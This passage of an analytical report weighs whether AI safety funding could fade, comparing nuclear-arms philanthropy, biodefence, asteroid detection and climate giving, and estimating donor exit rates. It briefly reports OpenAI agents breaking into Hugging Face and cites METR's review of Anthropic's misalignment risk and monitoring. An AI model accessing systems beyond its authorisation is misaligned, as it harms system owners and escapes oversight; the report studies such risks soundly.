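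The clearest votes concerned data centres. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Concern about AI's effect on the environment had also grown over the previous year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). A legislator could satisfy these voters by making data centres pay more for electricity, which would not make AI models safer.

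Public concern probably matters less to AI safety's existing donors than to politicians. Coefficient Giving was funding the field years before public interest rose in 2022, so it has less reason to leave if that interest falls. New donors may follow public opinion more closely, and government budgets depend on elected politicians.

### A law or treaty taken as a solution

The strongest precedent for this is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which ended American and Soviet nuclear tests above ground. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 per cent did by 1965. Boyer cites more than one survey source, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but the peace movement shrank as well. The Student Peace Union's national conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but only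 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded.

The weapons programmes continued after the treaty. The United States conducted more nuclear tests in the next five years than in the previous five, and both superpowers built more destructive missiles. The INF Treaty, which 76 per cent of Americans approved of, also left the long-range arsenals untouched.

A law requiring independent tests of AI models could have a similar effect. Most Americans say they want such standards, and many might stop thinking about the problem once the law passed, even if the testers lacked money or missed the most dangerous failures.

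The strongest reason to think the danger from AI won't come to seem past is that AI laws have to deal with new models every few months, while the INF Treaty covered a fixed set of missiles that inspectors could count. The EU and California also require companies to report serious incidents, which could keep the subject in the news. But few people paid attention to underground nuclear tests, even though they were no secret. Incident reports would sustain concern only if regulators published them and journalists thought them worth covering.

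Some relief after a good law would be reasonable. Boyer accepts that fear of nuclear war fell after 1963 partly because relations between the superpowers had improved. A law would also require companies to keep paying for tests after the public lost interest, though it wouldn't require donors to keep funding independent research.

### Apparent technical success

In the 1960s experts reassured the public with the theory that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack if both could retaliate. Boyer argues that nuclear strategy helped cause public apathy because it was reassuring and so complex that few citizens could judge whether the experts were right.

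Technical fixes also solved only part of the problem. American engineers developed coded locks, called permissive action links, to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero mention the locks as a safety technology that the United States shared with the Soviet Union. The locks could not prevent a war that a president had ordered.

AI models might likewise behave well for several years, leading donors to believe that researchers had solved the main problem. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows why they could be wrong. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or the training meant to align the models.

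The reason matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a catastrophe requires both a model able to cause it and a failure of the safeguards.

risk = chance the model is able × chance the safeguards then fail

If the first chance is 1 per cent and the safeguards fail 50 per cent of the time, the risk is 0.5 per cent. If the first chance rises to 80 per cent as models improve, the risk becomes 40 per cent, although the safeguards are no worse. Observers would also have learned very little about the safeguards from the quiet years, because a period without a catastrophe was 99.5 per cent likely at the start, and excellent safeguards that fail only 1 per cent of the time would have raised that to 99.99 per cent.

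An optimist could reply that weak safeguards would cause smaller failures first, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Such incidents make it harder to believe that the problem is solved, but only if someone detects them and makes them public. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples withheld from the public led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

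Technical work on safety could also really succeed, and donors should then spend less. Good behaviour from models clearly able to cause a catastrophe would be much stronger evidence of success than good behaviour from the models METR considered.

### A market slump that makes warnings look mistaken

The parallel with nuclear risk is looser here because nuclear weapons had no share price. The closest equivalent is a forecast whose date passes without the predicted event. In 1982, nearly half of Americans thought a nuclear war was likely within ten years, and by 1992 none had happened. A likely event may still not occur, but people who remembered the warnings had some reason to discount later ones.

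Many warnings about AI also come with dates. If AI shares crashed and progress slowed, critics could call those who gave them alarmists, and legislators would feel less urgency. The same slump would reduce the wealth of many AI safety donors.

Share prices, however, reflect expected profits. A crash would not remove the abilities of existing models, and the leading companies would probably keep trying to build more capable ones with whatever money they had left. These are strong reasons to think the danger would remain, but they may not persuade a public that has just watched an industry fail to deliver what it promised.

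A slump could also push AI down the list of public concerns by making people worry about their jobs, as the recession did to nuclear war in 1982. But fear of war then rose from 3 to 27 per cent in a little over two years as people worried less about unemployment. If concern about AI recovered as quickly, a slump would not keep it low for the five years that a fade in funding requires. Concern might even rise during the slump if people blamed AI for the lost jobs.

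### Familiarity without catastrophe

In 1946 Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan for international control of atomic energy, warned that time "habituates us to existing conditions". Concern can fade quickly even after a near-disaster. Just after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, 31 per cent of Americans named Cuba as the most important problem, but by September 1963 only 3 per cent did, according to *Poll Trends*, a review of surveys about the crisis.

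The main reason to expect that AI safety funding won't fade in the same way is that AI's abilities keep growing and people encounter it in their daily lives. Nuclear arsenals shrank after the Cold War, and most people never saw a warhead.

A technology's growth alone is not enough to sustain public concern about it. After 1963, nuclear weapons became more numerous and more accurate, but public concern collapsed. Boyer attributes this to a loss of immediacy. Testing had moved underground, the government talked less about civil defence, and novels and films about nuclear war became rarer. The argument that AI will remain a concern therefore depends mostly on how visible AI is.

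A visible technology can also reassure people. By 1973 the United States had 37 nuclear power plants, and officials promised cheap electricity and medical wonders. Boyer argues that this hopeful image of the atom partly offset the frightening one. AI's benefits are more direct, and most people who use it every day come to no obvious harm.

So far, though, Americans have not become calmer about AI as they have grown more familiar with it. In September 2026, YouGov found that concern was rising quickly, although many people also expected large benefits. This is better evidence that concern will last than the growth of AI's abilities is, but it covers only a few years of widespread use.

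Public concern about AI could also last but shift to other harms. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said of the university's poll that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Everyday contact with AI probably draws more attention to fraud, lost jobs and electricity bills than to a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Politicians and donors could then spend more on these problems and less on preventing the most severe harm, much as foundations broadened what they meant by "security" after the Cold War.

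## Other risks whose funding rose and fell, and a worked forecast

Other fields can show whether funding usually falls after a danger drops out of the news, provided they are not chosen for what happened to their funding. To be included here, a cause must aim to prevent large-scale harm and have at least ten years of funding data. US biodefence after the 2001 anthrax attacks, asteroid detection and climate philanthropy all qualify.

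| Case | Who pays | Starting level | About ten years later | Change after inflation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health department's biodefence work | Government | $4.11bn for 2005 | $4.10bn requested for 2014 | Down 18% | Most of the money also serves ordinary public health |
| NASA's asteroid programme | Government | $3.7m in 2009 | $157m in 2019 | Up about 36-fold | It helped NASA with other goals |
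| Climate change mitigation | Foundations | Nearly $0.9bn in 2015 | $6bn in 2024 | Up about fivefold | New donors |

### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in the autumn of 2001. The health department's biodefence budget rose from $294 million that year to $4.11 billion for 2005, according to the official chart *HHS Biodefense Funding*. Funding remained high although no comparable attack followed. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) puts civilian biodefence funding across the government at $5.84 billion in 2006 and $6.69 billion in the 2014 request, a fall of only 2 per cent after inflation.

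The main reason is that most biodefence money goes to programmes that also have other uses, such as research on infectious disease. These programmes made up 88 per cent of the 2014 request. Between 2006 and 2012, spending on them fell by 14 per cent after inflation, while spending on programmes solely for biodefence fell by 37 per cent.

New dangers also gave the programmes new reasons to exist. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID-19* describes how the SARS outbreak of 2003 and the bird flu scare of 2005 turned attention to natural pandemics. In 2006 Congress set up an agency to develop drugs and vaccines against both natural and man-made threats. The programmes also had support from both parties, and *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) credits both President Bush and President Obama with supporting them.

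The total stayed stable despite a large cut within it, as in Cooperative Threat Reduction. The 2014 request for preparing hospitals was 46 per cent below the 2006 level, or 54 per cent after inflation. Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli (2020) report in *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* that this programme's budget kept shrinking until 2018, so its funding probably did fade, although it was the only federal money for preparing the healthcare system. The total also somewhat overstates biodefence funding, because agencies had merged some biodefence programmes into larger budget lines, so Sell and Watson had to count the whole line.

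An AI safety institute whose tests also help prevent cyberattacks might keep its budget for the same reasons. Its work on models that escape human control would have fewer other uses, and could shrink without much effect on the total budget.

### Asteroid detection

In 1998 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years. NASA eventually did so. A 2005 law added a harder target, 90 per cent of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but provided no money. NASA's search budget was still less than $4 million in 2009, and by January 2019 NASA had found only about 40 per cent of the asteroids covered by the 2005 target.

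The budget then grew quickly, though the case for looking for asteroids had not changed. Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, argues that the search became useful for other purposes. The Obama administration wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid, so NASA had to find a suitable one. Congress later began paying for a spacecraft to test whether an impact could deflect an asteroid, before NASA had formally asked for it. Dreier suspects that legislators wanted to help the Maryland laboratory that managed the project, which had no other planetary mission coming. The test accounted for $98 million of the $157 million budget in 2019. Excluding the test, the budget still grew about 13-fold after inflation.

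SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* gives more credit to the meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013. But by then the White House had already decided to ask for the search budget to be doubled to $40 million. Frightening events seem to have had more influence on the laws than on the budget. In a later paper, Dreier links Congress's asteroid mandates to a near miss in 1989, a comet's collision with Jupiter in 1994 and the approach of the asteroid Apophis in 2004.

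This kind of growth lasts only as long as the other purposes do. The Planetary Society's *Day of Action Deep Prep* says the programme receives about $200 million a year but calls that funding "tenuous". Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder* reports that the Trump administration's plan for 2026 would have cut NASA's science budget, which includes asteroid work, by 47 per cent. The plan also proposed ending a mission that could have studied the asteroid Apophis when it passes within 20,000 miles of Earth in 2029, according to *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), by the agency's Office of Inspector General.

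### Climate philanthropy

Of the three cases, only climate concerns private donors. Foundations gave nearly $900 million to climate change mitigation in 2015 and at least $1.9 billion in 2020, according to Devex's *Climate change philanthropy is rising but not quickly enough*, which attributes much of the growth to new donors such as the Bezos Earth Fund. Menon and Dooley (2026), in *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*, put the 2024 total at $6 billion, 30 per cent more than in 2023, and say early signs suggest 2025 was no lower.

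These figures probably overstate the growth a little, because ClimateWorks, the foundation group that compiles them, has become better at finding grants. They also leave out gifts from individuals. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that the 2024 total including those gifts was between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion, a range so wide that a large fall in individual giving could go unnoticed.

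Climate philanthropy has also lost large programmes, but total giving to climate work has continued to rise. MacArthur, for example, has been winding down a climate programme more than three times the size of its nuclear one.

### Two cases that fit the rule badly

COVID-19 is too recent for a ten-year comparison of pandemic preparedness funding. Sen-Crowe and colleagues found that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's funding for prevention and preparedness fell in the decade before the pandemic. In the spring of 2025, experts and skilled forecasters consulted by GiveWell expected US spending on global health aid to fall by about 50 per cent over the next few years, with estimates ranging from 15 to 90 per cent. Health aid covers far more than pandemics, so this forecast is only indirect evidence that the lessons of COVID-19 are being forgotten.

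Private funding, by contrast, has grown. Coefficient Giving increased its biosecurity grants from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million by September 2026. The pandemic was probably not the main cause, since most of this growth came five or six years after it began.

Work on the year-2000 problem had an end date from the start. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies paid programmers to fix them before 1 January 2000, and most of the work then stopped because it was finished. That would count as a fade under the definition used here, but a harmless one. It is a poor guide to AI safety because AI safety work has no such end date.

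### What the wider comparison can show

None of the three main cases faded in the period covered. By Laplace's rule of succession, the estimated chance that the next case fades is (0 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 20 per cent. Adding the nuclear field as a fourth case that did fade raises the estimate to (1 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 33 per cent.

Both figures may be too low. Requiring ten years of data favours fields whose funding lasted, because people keep counting money in fields that still have plenty of it. ClimateWorks has published six editions of its analysis, but nobody measured nuclear funding at its peak in the 1980s. Asteroid and climate funding were also still growing at the end of their ten years, so their data don't show what happens after a peak.

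In its private funding, AI safety most resembles climate philanthropy. In both, ordinary economic activity keeps adding to the danger, and recent technology fortunes have paid for much of the growth in giving. The comparison is open to dispute, because climate donors can measure emissions and the falling price of solar power, while AI safety donors, like nuclear donors, are trying to prevent something that has not happened. AI safety also depends more heavily on a single donor than climate philanthropy does.

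Climate funding is the better comparison for AI safety if funding ends when a danger seems past, because neither climate change nor AI risk is likely to seem past soon, but nuclear funding is the better one if funding ends when a large donor leaves. Foundations left the nuclear field more because of their own strategies and leadership than because they thought the danger was over, so it is worth estimating how often such exits happen.

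### How often large nuclear funders left

A funder-year is one funder active for one year. Four large nuclear funders left in roughly 170 funder-years, which gives a yearly exit rate, h:

h = exits ÷ funder-years = 4 ÷ 170 ≈ 2.4 per cent

chance of leaving within ten years = 1 − (1 − h)^10 ≈ 21 per cent

The 170 is a rough count. The recorded dates are 1973 to 2009 for Ford, 1984 to 2021 for MacArthur, 2008 to 2014 for Hewlett, at least 1988 to 2001 for the W. Alton Jones Foundation, and 1983 to the present for Carnegie, the only one still active. These five total 135 funder-years. The table shows how the result changes when other funders are added.

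| Funders counted | Funder-years | Exits | Yearly rate | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough count | 170 | 4 | 2.4% | 21% |
| Carnegie, Ford, Hewlett, Jones, MacArthur | 135 | 4 | 3.0% | 26% |
| The same five and Ploughshares (since 1981) | 180 | 4 | 2.2% | 20% |
| Those six, John Merck (1987–2001) and Winston (1986–2000) | 208 | 6 | 2.9% | 25% |
| All foundations in international security, 1984–1994 | – | 50 (net) | 10.4% | 67% |

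Errors in the dates hardly matter. If Jones began five years earlier than recorded, the ten-year figure for the first five funders falls by less than one percentage point.

The choice of funders matters much more. The last row uses the count that fell from 75 foundations to 25 in a decade. That count includes many small donors, for whom peace may have been a minor interest, and covers a period when the whole field was shrinking. It also understates departures, because each new foundation offsets one that left. A large donor with its own specialist staff is probably more like the big funders in the upper rows, but the last row is a reason not to assume that a rate of 2 or 3 per cent is typical of donors in general.

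Four exits are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. With 180 funder-years, the 95 per cent range for a funder's chance of leaving within ten years is about 6 to 44 per cent. And the method assumes a constant rate, although foundations are more likely to leave when they change presidents or review their strategy.

### If Coefficient Giving left

The 21 per cent applies to one particular funder. If five funders each had that chance of leaving within ten years and decided independently, the chance that at least one would leave would be about 69 per cent. Most of these departures would do limited damage to AI safety, because Coefficient Giving alone provides more than half of the private money.

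On Manifund's figures, the other funders would give $852 million a year, $74 million short of half the 2026 total, so one more donor the size of Macroscopic would be enough to prevent a fade at first. But with inflation at 3 per cent a year, half the 2026 total would be about $1.07 billion in 2031 prices, and without a new donor the other funders would have to increase their giving by about a quarter to reach it.

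They might also give less than they plan. If the four whose $650 million is based on targets and estimates gave half that, Coefficient's departure would remove about 65 per cent of the total.

New donors would change the picture considerably if they arrived first. The table assumes that Coefficient gives $1 billion a year and then stops.

| New money each year | Total before the exit | Total after | Fall |
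|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.85bn | $0.85bn | 54% |
| $0.15bn | $2.00bn | $1.00bn | 50% |
| $1.00bn | $2.85bn | $1.85bn | 35% |
| $1.85bn | $3.70bn | $2.70bn | 27% |

The last row assumes that AI safety gets 5 per cent of the $37 billion a year that Ransohoff expects from AI wealth. Losing Coefficient would then be comparable to the nuclear field's loss of W. Alton Jones or MacArthur. Each of those losses was serious but not enough to cause a fade on its own.

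### Published forecasts

Few people have published forecasts of AI safety spending, and the oldest forecasts have been inaccurate. Charles (2021), in *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant towards AI risk reduction*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about the funder now called Coefficient Giving. They estimated that it would grant $75.5 million in 2025. The funder reports $351 million, more than four times as much.

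Forecasters in the same series predicted that Coefficient's AI grants in 2030 would be $142 million, with a range of $64 million to $395 million. Even the top of that range is 60 per cent below the $1 billion planned for 2026. It is more likely that the forecasters did not foresee the rise in funding than that they expected a fade. Their 2030 range for biosecurity was also too low, ending at $68 million, less than half of what Coefficient had already committed in 2026. Only about 20 people answered each question, and Rethink Priorities' *An analysis of Metaculus predictions of future EA resources, 2025 and 2030* had noted low participation within weeks of the launch.

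*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) forecasts funding from the donors' wealth, estimating how much of it they can sell, how fast they will give and what share will go to AI safety narrowly defined. In its central case, new money rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and stays there until 2035. The field can use only $0.92 billion of this in 2028, because organisations need time to hire, and about $20 billion has accumulated unspent by 2032.

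Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and the jump in 2028 comes from assuming that OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares become easy to sell at the same time. Anthropic has since listed its shares, while OpenAI's listing has moved to 2027, so the money may arrive more gradually. The result also depends heavily on the size of ownership stakes. If Anthropic's founders owned one percentage point more of the company, that would add about $326 million a year.

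The unspent $20 billion could serve as a reserve, and in cash it would cover giving at the 2026 level for more than ten years. But if donors left it in AI shares, it would lose value just when grantees needed it.

Astralis has set a goal of $100 million for 2027, the same as in 2026. No published forecast appears to cover what governments or AI companies will spend on safety.

### Donors who own the same shares

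The central case in Chuzeville's model has only two sources of money, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. Anthropic's staff and its planned Public Benefit Fund add more donors, but all three Anthropic sources depend on the same share price. Berger told Asterisk that estimates of the new giving depend on the valuations of "two specific and potentially volatile companies".

Those valuations also tend to move together, since investors in both companies are betting on demand for AI. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares fell by about 10 per cent to $87.28 the day after its listing, as large technology and chip companies also lost value. The fall took about $13 billion off the value of the founders' pledge, roughly seven times what all private funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. A single day is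 little evidence about long-term giving, but Reuters also reports that the company was worth about 40 times its past year's sales, and at that price its shares could fall a long way and stay down.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for the forecast. Suppose two donors each have a 21 per cent chance of leaving within ten years. If their reasons are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 0.21 × 0.21, or about 4 per cent. Now suppose each donor's total chance of leaving is still 21 per cent, but it includes a 10 per cent chance of a slump that would make both leave. If their other reasons are unrelated, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 per cent.

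Adding more donors does not solve the problem if they all depend on the same shares. Five such donors would all leave whenever the slump came, which is 10 per cent of the time, while five unrelated donors would almost never all leave in the same decade. A forecast that treated donors with the same shares as independent would greatly understate the chance of losing them all.

Besides depending on the same share prices, many of these donors read the same research and take advice from the same few organisations, so one change of opinion could affect several of them at once. A dollar from a donor with unrelated wealth and separate advisers therefore protects the field more than another dollar from an Anthropic shareholder.

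### A combined estimate

There are two main ways for private funding to fade: Coefficient Giving could leave without others filling the gap, or a lasting slump could halve giving across the field. If the two are independent, then over ten years:

chance of a fade = 1 − (1 − exit × gap unfilled) × (1 − slump)

| Assumptions | Coefficient leaves | Gap stays unfilled | Slump halves giving for five years | Chance of a fade |
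|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's donors | 21% | 50% | 10% | 19% |
| Much more AI wealth | 21% | 10% | 20% | 22% |
| Optimistic | 6% | 25% | 5% | 6% |
| Pessimistic | 44% | 75% | 20% | 46% |

Only the exit rates come from the nuclear record. The other inputs are judgements, which readers can replace with their own. The formula leaves out other causes of a fade, such as a plan to spend most of the money in the next few years or a solution to the technical problem, so the true chance is probably somewhat higher.

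The 19 per cent for today's donors is close to the 20 per cent from the three comparison cases, but the two methods share no data and the agreement is coincidental. The second row is more informative because it shows that, on these assumptions, a large inflow of AI wealth would hardly change the overall chance of a fade. The field would depend much less on Coefficient but more on AI share prices. The chance of a fade would fall substantially only if the new donors sold many of their shares before a slump, or if more of the money came from outside the AI industry.
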